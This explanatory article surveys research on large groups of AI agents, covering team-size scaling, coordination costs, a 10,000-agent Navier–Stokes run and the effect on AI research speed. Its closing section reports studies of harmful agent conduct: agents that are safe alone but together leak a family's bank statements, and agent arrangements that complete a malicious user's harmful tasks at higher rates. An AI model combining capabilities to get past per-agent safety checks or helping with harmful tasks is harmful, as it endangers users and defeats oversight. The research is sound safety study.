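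The statistical evidence for the threshold is limited. The threshold is the ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of these, the effect of the number of agents, can't be distinguished from zero. The other measures how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score. Kim and colleagues treat it as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect after accounting for their 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. However, the threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though each combination included only 20 tasks.

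The full regression explains only about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations that the researchers held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's intelligence, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the coordination measures together add almost nothing to the prediction of scores. The full regression is better at ranking topologies, and the researchers say that it picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations on benchmarks it has already seen.

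This study's figures changed between versions. The December 2025 version covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported an average effect of −3.5%, compared with −0.3% in the latest version. It also reported an R² of 0.513, and 0.89 for benchmarks left out of the fitting. The latest version drops the 0.89 claim and describes predicting absolute scores on unfamiliar benchmarks as a challenge. The summary that Kim and colleagues wrote for Google's research blog in January 2026 still has the older figures.

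### What "17 times the errors" means

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and teams whose coordinator checked the work amplified them 4.4 times. The single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, so no system could fail even twice as often, and the 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often.

Kim and colleagues estimated these figures by analysing the tokens in the traces, the written records of what the agents did to reach an answer. The failure rates for whole tasks differ far less. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. Presumably most of the errors in the traces never affect the final result. In the regression, error amplification by itself had no detectable link to performance.

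Central checking still seems to help. Agents working alone left out information they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% when a coordinator combined the results. But more complicated arrangements can add errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a central coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid topology, where agents also talked to each other directly. For a risk estimate, the failure rate on whole tasks is a better starting point than the factor of 17.

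### A harder test for teams, and one at equal cost

One objection to such comparisons is that the benchmarks give teams little work to divide. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. In both SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, 98% of the sampled tasks were either a single piece of work or steps that mostly had to be done in order. The same was true of 74% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Teams would be unlikely to do well on such tasks even if they coordinated well.

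The researchers built 48 tasks with several substantial parts that depend on each other. They tested one single-agent system and four multi-agent systems, each with two underlying models. With GPT-6 Luna, the best team made 22.6% of the possible progress and the single agent made 17.7%. With DeepSeek-Flash, the scores were 23.9% and 21.9%. The other three teams stayed below 10% with both models. No system completed more than three of the 48 tasks.

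Teams often look better than they are because they use more computation. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic that stepped in when the executor got stuck. All roles used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with fixed weights. An automated search improved the prompts, with the same limit on model calls for the team as for the single agent.

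The team succeeded on 103 of 134 simulated household tasks, and the single agent on 101. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, so nearly all the improvement came from better instructions for the executor. On a simulated shopping site, the team scored lower than the single agent (0.185 against 0.245), though this difference could also be due to chance.

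The researchers gave the team and the single agent the same number of calls during the search for better prompts, but in the final test the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent made 18.0. So the team used 1.8 times as many calls and only matched the single agent's performance. In another comparison, the team also got two to three times the single agent's computation during the search, and both solved 73.9% of the tasks.

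This result is fair evidence against a popular design, but it is narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 may be too weak to play three different roles. The team's three members also took turns advising on one action at a time, so the team had the overhead of coordination but could not gain speed by working in parallel.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, the agents depended on each other less. A team of 45 searched 15 open-source software projects for vulnerabilities, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, but one agent's oversight didn't damage another's work. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the core directories that the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, both methods needed a similar number of tokens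 per vulnerability. The team's advantage probably came mainly from its freedom to look wherever it expected to find the most, but coordination at least didn't cancel out the gain.

### The search for a best team size

If coordination costs grow with the number of agents, adding more should do harm beyond some team size. Kim and colleagues looked for this size in teams of up to nine agents. The older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven when the agents all talked to each other, and gained little beyond five when they had a coordinator. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scores fell only when a team grew from 64 to 100 agents. These results don't show a common optimal team size, and there is no strong reason to expect one.

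The clearest peak in accuracy comes from a game invented by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) showed each agent only a small piece of a country's flag, and the agents had to work out the country by exchanging guesses. In the group-size test, all the agents ran on GPT-4o and talked in pairs, with one randomly chosen speaker and one listener at a time. *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's summary for NTT Research, describes groups of 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy rose up to 16 agents, was flat at 32 and then declined, while token use rose with each added agent.

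This is surprising because every additional agent brought new evidence. A hundred and twenty-eight pieces of a flag contain far more information than 16, and a person who could lay them side by side would identify the country more easily. The larger groups had the evidence but failed to combine it. In one example, four agents had too little evidence, while 16 agreed on France, the right answer. A group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has vertical bands of red and white. Many pieces fit both countries, and in a large group each answer can have enough supporters for the split to persist.

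The peak at 16 agents might partly reflect the experiment's limit on agents' memory, in which case a longer memory might move the peak. Each agent remembered at most eight messages, which could cover about half of the other agents in a group of 16 but only 6% in a group of 128. How agents communicate clearly matters in other versions of the game. When all agents could see all current guesses, better instructions on how to use them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In groups of eight, teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams with only one of these models.

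The measure of accuracy also affects how bad the decline looks. Pavlova and Tanaka measured the average share of agents that ended up with the right country, so a group that splits evenly between France and Peru scores about 50%. This average fell as groups grew, but one kind of risk fell too, because it became less common for nearly all agents to agree on a wrong answer. A user may well prefer a divided group to one that is unanimously wrong, because the disagreement is a warning. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions about deployed systems from their game.

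A study of software teams seems to show another optimum, near eight agents. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a library system and an online shop. Their title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, in which he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He based this partly on the number of pairs of people who may need to talk, which is N(N − 1)/2, or 45 pairs for a team of ten and 4,950 for a team of a hundred.

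The optimal team size in this study is the one at which each agent used the fewest tokens on average, which was about eight agents for most applications and six for one. That is a strange thing to minimise, because the user pays for the whole team's tokens. Total token use kept rising with the number of agents, so a single agent was the cheapest. Larger teams might still be worth the extra cost if they deliver better software or deliver it sooner, but the comparison of team sizes doesn't measure either. The figure of eight therefore shouldn't serve as a rule for how many agents to use.

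### Would better training and design remove these costs?

These costs may come from the way people currently train and organise agents, and the number of agents may itself do little harm. Until recently, most models learned to work with a user and a set of tools, not with dozens of other agents as equals. The organisation that Zarov and colleagues built, for example, helped the model they had trained for it and mostly hurt the others.

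Anthropic ran an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. They shared a forum and a code repository, and each agent had its own virtual machine. To add code to the common version, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal that takes effect only when someone merges it. Anthropic recorded what fraction of pull requests the groups merged and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

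The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, coordinated badly, and the share of pull requests merged fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, the groups opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their work, but mainly because their agents stayed out of each other's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 kept merging at a high rate while its agents also shared code, though the amount of sharing was high only relative to the other models.

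A steep decline in one generation of models largely disappeared in the next, even though the task, tools and number of agents were the same. This is good evidence that the model matters a great deal. Anthropic also tried changing the instructions, by assigning roles and by appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither changed the results much.

The experiment does not show that larger groups achieved more. A merged pull request is a sign of orderly work, but orderly work can still produce a bad game. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. Sonnet 5 seems to have made coordination easier, but finding out whether 80 of its agents built a better game than ten would require scoring the finished game at each group size.

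In *MonoScale*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a router, a model that splits up a task, hands the parts to specialised agents. Simply adding agents to the pool eventually lowered the system's score on the GAIA benchmark. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the router, the score fell from 55.8% with five available agents to 49.1% with ten. With a smaller Qwen3 router, it peaked at 46.1% with seven agents and fell to 42.4% with ten. The router lacked information about what the new agents were good at and sent them unsuitable work.

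Shao and colleagues address this by giving each new agent a few generated practice tasks, recording its successes and failures, and turning them into written advice for the router. If the advice doesn't seem to help, the router can ignore the new agent. They report stable gains as the pool grows, and they prove that under certain assumptions performance can't fall, because the router always has the option of working without the newcomer.

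*MonoScale*'s main assumption is that adding an agent doesn't affect plans that don't use it. This is reasonable for a pool of specialists that wait until the router calls them. It would be wrong for a hundred agents that edit the same code or compete for the same machine, because there an agent can slow down the others without being called. *MonoScale* therefore removes the problem of not knowing the other agents. It deals less with waiting, conflicting edits and outdated information, which get worse when many agents work at once.

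Gunther's formula helps separate what training could change from what design could change. Suppose better models need only a tenth of the work to keep two agents consistent, so that b falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Throughput would then peak at about 97 agents instead of about 31, and the peak would rise from 9 to 14 times the throughput of one agent. But with all-to-all coordination, a team of a thousand would still be slower than a team of a hundred.

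Changing the topology can do more. If each agent has to stay consistent with only nine others, however large the team, the term that grew with N² grows only with N. With the original b, throughput then levels off near 17 times that of one agent instead of falling. This only works if the task has parts with few connections between them, as the financial analyses did and the Minecraft planning tasks did not.

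Neither change removes Amdahl's 20-fold limit on speedup, which comes from the 5% of the work that can't be divided. If the formula describes agents at all, the reply is right about the decline and wrong about the diminishing returns. The computer scientist John Gustafson described one way around the limit in 1988. People who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, and the indivisible part of a problem often grows more slowly than the rest. A thousand agents may therefore be a sensible way to attempt a job that ten agents couldn't do, even if they are a poor way to finish a small job sooner.

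## What very large groups of agents have gained

Developers who run hundreds or thousands of agents hope for results that a smaller group would never reach, or for the same results sooner. One successful run can't show which they got. To find out, someone has to let a smaller group work for longer and see whether it catches up or stops improving at a lower level.

### A hundred agents with more or less time

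Anthropic has made this comparison with up to 100 agents. With each major model it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reports multi-agent tests on two benchmarks, BrowseComp for web research and ProgramBench for software. A correction in June changed part of the description of the set-ups from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A team with an unlimited budget may score higher simply because it uses more tokens.

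The card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Understanding AI reports that the biggest improvement in the card's multi-agent results came from going from one agent to ten, and that the gains beyond ten were much smaller. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30. The smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so on these tasks the last 90 agents mostly made the work faster.

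Smaller groups can catch up either because extra agents add nothing in the long run or because every group approaches the task's maximum score. In the second case, the test can't show whether 100 agents would get further on a harder problem. Zarov and colleagues, who adopted the card's way of measuring time, explain that it excludes delays such as queueing on the servers. A customer who has to wait for enough hardware to run 100 agents at once may therefore see less of the speed-up.

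Large groups aren't always faster over short periods either. Zarov and colleagues repeated one of the card's experiments with their own organisations, each with a chief agent and up to eight specialists. They gave an organisation and a single agent 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a question, then let the chief write the final report without a time limit. The organisation did worse than the single agent at three minutes, when planning and hiring took up much of the time, and better at the other three limits.

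However, more time doesn't always help a small group. On Wang and colleagues' network classification task, single agents scored 52.0 on average after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Teams of two scored 57.4 after 6 hours, which is also 12 agent-hours. But the better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6, so the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from working together. The agents had planned for 12 hours and might have paced themselves differently with a 6-hour limit.

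### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI has used a group a hundred times as large as Anthropic's. In September 2026, it announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe how fluids flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The futurist Ramez Naam wrote on the blog Noahpinion that around 10,000 agents worked concurrently during an 88-hour run. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working nonstop. Zarov and colleagues specify that the 10,000 agents were in the group that made the final proof, so the total may have been larger.

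The proof is too new to count as established. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute can't have recognised this one yet.

If the proof holds, it shows that 10,000 agents running on this model were enough, but not that so many were needed. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of multi-agent work, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that 10,000 were needed and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI hasn't run that experiment because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Without a smaller run for comparison, the most famous result from a very large group provides no evidence about α or the best number of agents.

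Brown also gave most of the credit to the unreleased model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". His judgement deserves weight because he knows far more about the run than outsiders do, and because he works on multi-agent systems and might be expected to play them up, but it isn't a measurement. If an older model would have failed even with 10,000 copies, and one copy of the new model would have needed years, then both the new model and the large group were necessary, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to test an older and a newer model, each in a small and a large group. The announced run is only one of these four combinations.

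Training probably matters as well. Brown has said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other and a reason to cooperate. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. If group training also makes a model better at working by itself, it becomes even harder to distinguish "the model" from "the group".

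### A game that single agents never finished

There is better evidence, from much smaller groups, that a team can do something new. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. These are small puzzle games with 6 to 10 levels each and no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. The researchers ran 64 trials with a single agent on every game, and 20 trials each with teams of three and five.

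The teams had no manager and no assigned roles. Members wrote their findings and failures to a shared log, and each had to start with a different approach. They were supposed to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of their own. These rules were meant to stop the whole team from settling on a poor idea early.

Teams of three agents finished 4.6% of games, while the best of three independent agents finished 1.4%. For groups of five, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. It would take 13 independent agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five.

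This result doesn't fit the claim that capability grows more slowly than the number of agents. Single agents finished fewer than 1% of games, so going from one agent to a team of five multiplied success by more than eight, which makes α at least 1.3. Between three agents and five, α is about 1.1. Capability therefore grew faster than N in this experiment, though it couldn't do so for long because success rates can't exceed 100%. The result also rests on few games. The teams of five ever finished only four of the 25 games, and two of those account for 33 of their 40 successes.

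The most striking of the four is a game called LP85. No single agent finished it in 64 trials, while teams of five finished it in 65% of theirs. A single agent might still finish it occasionally, since its true success rate could be as high as 4.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only about 21% of the time, and matching the team would take at least 22 agents, so luck can't explain the gap.

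Giving a single agent more moves didn't close the gap either. Park and colleagues gave one agent five times the usual number, the same total as the team of five. On LP85, its success rate was at most 10% on every level. On another game, SB26, it never finished, while five independent agents succeeded about 8% of the time and the team 15%. When the researchers instead divided one agent's usual moves among the five team members, the team did worse than the single agent on both games. Each member apparently needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing.

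The ability was new for Sonnet 4.6, but Park and colleagues mention that more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. They chose a weaker model to leave room for teams to make a difference. This fits Brown's view that the model matters more than the group. It also suggests that a group can give a model some abilities that would otherwise arrive with a later model.

The researchers' second task was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Independent agents and teams of three each got 180 agent-hours, split into 60 solo runs and 20 team runs of three hours each. The best solo run filled 88.3% of the rectangle on average, and the best team run filled 94.5%. Giving solo agents 72 hours instead of three raised their best result only to 89.1%, so they seem to have got stuck on this task too. But two 72-hour runs by teams of four reached at most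 91.0%. The 94.5% came from one outstanding run out of 20, and the two longer runs didn't match it, so some of the teams' advantage comes from picking the best of many runs.

In the outstanding run, the agents built on each other's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rewrote the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of a piece. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. Other teams considered the same thorough search but couldn't make it run within the time limit.

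Park and colleagues think this works when agents can check whether a discovery is an improvement. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the available feedback may not rank partial solutions reliably, a team of two did better than one agent but no better than two independent attempts. A lack of reliable feedback may also partly explain why some teams in earlier sections did so badly. In Dylan and colleagues' household tasks, for instance, the team was no more than one task ahead of the single agent in any of the six categories, hard or easy.

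### Other gains, and what they cost

The organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained help separate the effect of communication from the effect of extra computing. The table compares organisations of different sizes with two alternatives. One is a single agent that had to keep working until it had used as many output tokens as the organisation with eight specialists. The other is eight agents that worked independently, after which a ninth run of the same model picked the best answer.

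| Benchmark | One agent | 2 specialists | 4 specialists | 8 specialists | One agent, equal tokens | 8 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
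| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (software) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

JobBench was the only benchmark where each increase in size helped. On the proofs, two specialists brought most of the gain, and eight did worse than four. On web research, independent agents did best, probably because at least one of the eight searches often finds the answer and the model can recognise it. Across the 14 benchmarks that included all three alternatives, the organisation beat the independent agents by less than a point on average.

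The organisation did stand out for speed. It took 48 minutes on average to produce a proof, compared with 132 minutes for the single agent with equal tokens. The independent agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation, because the user has to wait for the slowest of the eight and then for the selection. The organisation was slower on short tasks. On a set of medical questions that takes less than three minutes, it needed three times as long as one agent.

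These figures leave out queueing, and some teams are slower in practice. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compared solo agents with teams on ProgramBench. The teams got better results but cost more and took longer. They made 44 to 140 tool calls per task, depending on their instructions, compared with about 20 for a solo agent. The gains were largest on easy tasks, though a team meant to extend what a model can do would ideally help most on hard ones.

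In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the team of 45 agents used about four times as many tokens as the separate agents and could search more widely. The team still found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found, so the two methods are more complements than substitutes.

Anthropic's team of agents kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate throughout a long run. Because each separate finding adds to the total, this kind of work may have an α close to 1 until the supply of vulnerabilities runs low, although Anthropic would have to try other team sizes to confirm it. The choice of model also made a large difference, as the same set-up found 266 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview and 41 with Claude Opus 4.8.

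### How much effort ten times the agents provide

Economists studied this problem in human research before anyone ran groups of agents. In the 1990s, Charles Jones used the parameter λ to describe what happens when more researchers work at the same time. Some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, so economists call this "stepping on toes". If N researchers work in parallel, the effective effort per unit of time is

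E(N) = E(1) × N^λ

When λ = 1, researchers don't interfere with one another's work, so doubling their number doubles the effort, while at λ = 0 extra researchers contribute nothing.

Toby Ord estimates an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considers very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. With that exponent, ten times as many agents provide about 3 to 5 times the effective effort (10^0.5 to 10^0.7). They finish a fixed amount of work 3 to 5 times sooner, but the work takes two to three times as many agent-hours because ten times as many agents are running.

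To estimate λ, one needs two groups of different sizes that reach the same result. If the larger has k times as many agents and finishes s times as fast, then k^λ = s, so

λ = ln s / ln k

Some of the results above can be used to estimate λ. Zarov and colleagues' organisations had up to nine agents, counting the chief, and reached similar scores about three times as fast as one agent given the same number of tokens, which gives a λ of 0.5. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), agents planned routes for robots that must not collide. In the median, six agents finished a search about twice as fast as one agent, which gives a λ of 0.39.

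Both estimates are rough because they come from a single pair of group sizes, but they suggest that Ord's range is reasonable for small groups. λ also depends on how a group works. In Ilin and Richtárik's experiment, a coordinator checked every agent's proposal and at first combined only those that couldn't affect each other. When it could accept any combination that passed the check, the search took about 30% less time. For six agents, that is equivalent to raising λ by 0.2.

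Growth in output also depends on the type of task. Over the last part of training, the amount of code that Zarov and colleagues' organisations wrote grew with the number of specialists they hired, with an exponent of 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. When there is a fixed amount to build, additional agents soon have less to add. The researchers caution that they left the chief out of N, and that this alone would make proportional growth look like an exponent of about 0.73. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work.

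The table uses Ord's range to estimate how long smaller groups of agents would have needed to match the effective effort of the Navier–Stokes run, which used 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 92 days |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years |

On these assumptions, 1,000 agents would have needed two or three weeks and between a third and a half of the agent-hours. Brown's guess that they would have done nearly as well is therefore plausible if they had been given that much time. The row for one agent is much less believable because it assumes that a single agent can keep making progress for years, and the solo agents in the packing task had almost stopped making progress after three hours. The calculation also uses the same λ across four orders of magnitude and applies it to a different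 model from the one Ord studied.

### Would more agents speed up AI research?

The value of λ matters most for research on AI itself, where faster research could produce more capable successor models. People who expect this to cause very rapid progress disagree with people who don't about how much additional agents contribute.

Naam belongs to the second camp. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or less, so that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the one before. He contrasts this with the assumptions in models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. In one such model, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assume higher returns in a September 2026 paper. By Naam's account, doubling effective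 research labour in their model makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. At that rate (an exponent of about 1.38), ten times the labour would make software improve about 24 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues' exponent of 1.4 is compatible with Naam's logarithmic curves because they describe different quantities. Naam's curves show how well a group of agents does on a set of hard problems while the model stays the same, and the exponent concerns the rate at which AI software improves. A group's answer to one problem is only as good as its best idea, whereas improvements to software can add up. A thousand agents that each find a different small improvement may therefore speed up progress a great deal, even if none of them solves a harder problem than before.

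Even one experiment can produce both kinds of curve. Suppose a group's score depends on the logarithm of its total effective effort after time t:

S = a + b × ln(N^λ × t)

At a fixed time, each tenfold increase in the number of agents, N, adds the same number of points, so a plot of scores against N is logarithmic. But the time needed to reach a given score is proportional to 1/N^λ, a power law. With λ = 0.6 and ten points for each tenfold increase in effort, ten times as many agents score six points more, or reach the same score four times as fast. Naam's reading and Ord's estimate could therefore both be right about the same group of agents.

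This doesn't justify an exponent above 1, which would require each additional researcher to make the others more productive. Among the results above, that happened only in Park and colleagues' very small teams. Part of the difference may come from how "effective" labour is defined. If it already excludes duplicated work, doubling the number of agents less than doubles effective labour. With a λ of 0.6, the exponent for the actual number of agents would be 0.6 × 1.38, or 0.83, and over Ord's whole range it would be between 0.69 and 0.97. If Chan and colleagues' figure applies directly to the number of agents, it is well above anything measured in large groups.

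Whether progress speeds itself up depends on how these exponents compare with how quickly research gets harder. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many agents. Their effective effort rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is between 1.4 and 1.6 for Ord's range. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes 30% more research than the last, but slows if each takes 80% more. With an exponent of 1.38, progress would accelerate unless each doubling took more than 160% more research. With logarithmic returns, the benefit of doubling the number of agents keeps shrinking, so progress eventually slows for any fixed increase in difficulty, as Naam argues. These calculations leave out the possibility that better software also makes each agent smarter, which would favour acceleration.

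There is little direct evidence on whether the added speed has produced better successor models. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold, so experiments grew roughly as tokens to the power of 0.1. That is a very small gain, but token use doesn't measure the number of agents, and experiments need scarce computing power that no number of agents can replace. The count also doesn't show whether researchers chose better experiments. Naam adds that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If so, some of the added speed has gone into keeping progress steady as research gets harder.

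Brown doesn't expect AI research to speed up a hundredfold any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. If that lasted, a developer would have models in one year that would otherwise have taken three.

Park and colleagues' third task comes closest to testing this on actual AI research. Agents had to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Over 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best earlier human solution known to the researchers was 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour and needed about 20 hours to beat the human solution. When one member found a compact design, the other three adopted it within ten minutes and then improved different parts of it.

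Understanding AI suggests, based on results like this, that λ could be higher for AI research than Ord's range, since teams help most on long tasks where agents can check their progress. The digit task suits a team unusually well, though, because agents could submit a program and learn whether it passed. They could also do this repeatedly against the same test images, so the winning program may partly fit those images. By contrast, testing an idea for training a much larger model might take weeks and a great deal of hardware. Naam considers it an open question whether groups of agents can make the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks self-sustaining progress would require.

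## Counting the ways to fail: single failures, interactions and simultaneous failure

A thousand agents can do more damage than one simply because there are more of them. For risk to grow faster than the number of agents, something else has to change as well. Expected harm is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = N × chance that an agent fails × average harm per failure

If each agent's failure rate and the damage per failure stay the same as the group grows, expected harm grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, and the risk exponent β is 1. β can exceed 1 only if agents fail more often in larger groups or each failure does more damage. Harmful interactions can make failures more frequent, and simultaneous failures can make each one more damaging.

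### Agents that fail independently

In the flat search, each agent had a 0.1% chance of paying a fraudster. With 1,000 agents, the expected number of frauds was one and the chance of at least one was 63%. The expected number is the sum of the agents' individual chances, so doubling the number of agents doubles it. This holds even if their failures are correlated, as long as each agent's own chance stays the same.

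The chance of at least one failure can't grow faster than the number of agents, because it never exceeds N times the chance for one agent (Boole's inequality). Adding up the individual chances counts a run with three frauds three times, while the chance of at least one fraud counts it once. β for this probability is almost exactly 1 near ten agents, 0.58 near 1,000 and practically zero near 10,000, because by then a fraud is already almost certain.

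The increase from 0.1% to 63% is 632-fold, which is less than the thousandfold increase in agents. That more agents have more chances to fail is a good reason to expect linear growth in risk, but it gives no reason to expect faster growth.

### Counting pairs

Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in agents brings an 11,100-fold increase in pairs. If every pair had the same small chance of a harmful interaction, the expected number of harmful interactions would grow roughly with the square of the number of agents, N. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026), a paper on estimating the effort that AI projects need, applies this reasoning to testing. It puts the number of interaction tests at N(N − 1), or 999,000 for 1,000 agents, because it counts each pair twice, once in each direction.

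Two agents can harm each other's work only if something passes between them, so the total number of pairs is an upper bound on the number that can fail this way. The actual number depends on the system's topology.

| Who has contact with whom | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent with every other | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Separate teams of ten | 45 | 450 | 4,500 |
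| One coordinator with each of the others | 9 | 99 | 999 |

If each agent has contact with d others, there are N × d/2 pairs in contact. When d stays fixed, the number of pairs grows in proportion to N. When d grows as N^γ, the number of pairs grows as N^(1+γ), which reaches N² only if every agent deals with every other (γ = 1). That is hard in a large group because an agent with limited memory, like those in the Flag Game, can keep track of only a few others.

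Agents can also interact without messaging each other, because a shared file, code repository or server connects all the agents that use it. A diagram of who can message whom would not show these connections. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents got in each other's way just by flooding the same system, sending about 20,000 requests for every job it accepted.

Many contacts also can't do any harm. Two agents that read the same listing don't endanger the family, but two agents that can both pay from its bank account might pay the same deposit twice. Estimating risk would therefore require counting the pairs that interact and can cause damage. An interaction can also pass a failure from one agent to the next, so a single pair may account for more of the risk than its share of the count.

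### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

Some harm arises only when agents combine what they can do. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may be able to reach it together. This happens when the goal requires two capabilities and each agent has one of them. In the flat search, one agent might be able to read the family's bank statements but not write to outsiders, while another can write to landlords but can't see the statements. Together, they could leak the statements.

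According to the paper, a diagram with links between single capabilities can't represent this danger, because neither capability leads to the goal without the other. Counting pairs of agents has a similar weakness. If the goal required three capabilities, each held by a different agent, every pair would pass a safety test that the group of three would fail. The number of pairs is therefore an upper bound only for harm that takes two agents. Ten agents form 120 groups of three, and 1,000 form about 166 million.

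*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies a similar argument to approving agents one at a time. Suppose agents A1 and B2 are safe together, and so are A2 and B1. An inspector who approves agents that work safely together would approve all four. But A1 and B1 may be unsafe together, so a list of approved agents doesn't guarantee a safe system.

In this proof, each agent is dangerous only with its own counterpart, so the number of unsafe pairs grows in proportion to N. A group with 500 agents of each kind would contain 250,000 mixed pairs, but only 500 of them would be unsafe. The proof therefore doesn't imply that risk grows with N². Both papers show that dangerous combinations can exist, but finding out how common they are takes experiments.

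*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single agent and several arrangements of agents, 13 configurations in all, respond when a simulated malicious user asks for help with harmful tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the main model, completed the harmful task.

| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
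| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Coordinator and one general helper | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Four specialists, all-to-all | 7% | 21% | 14% |

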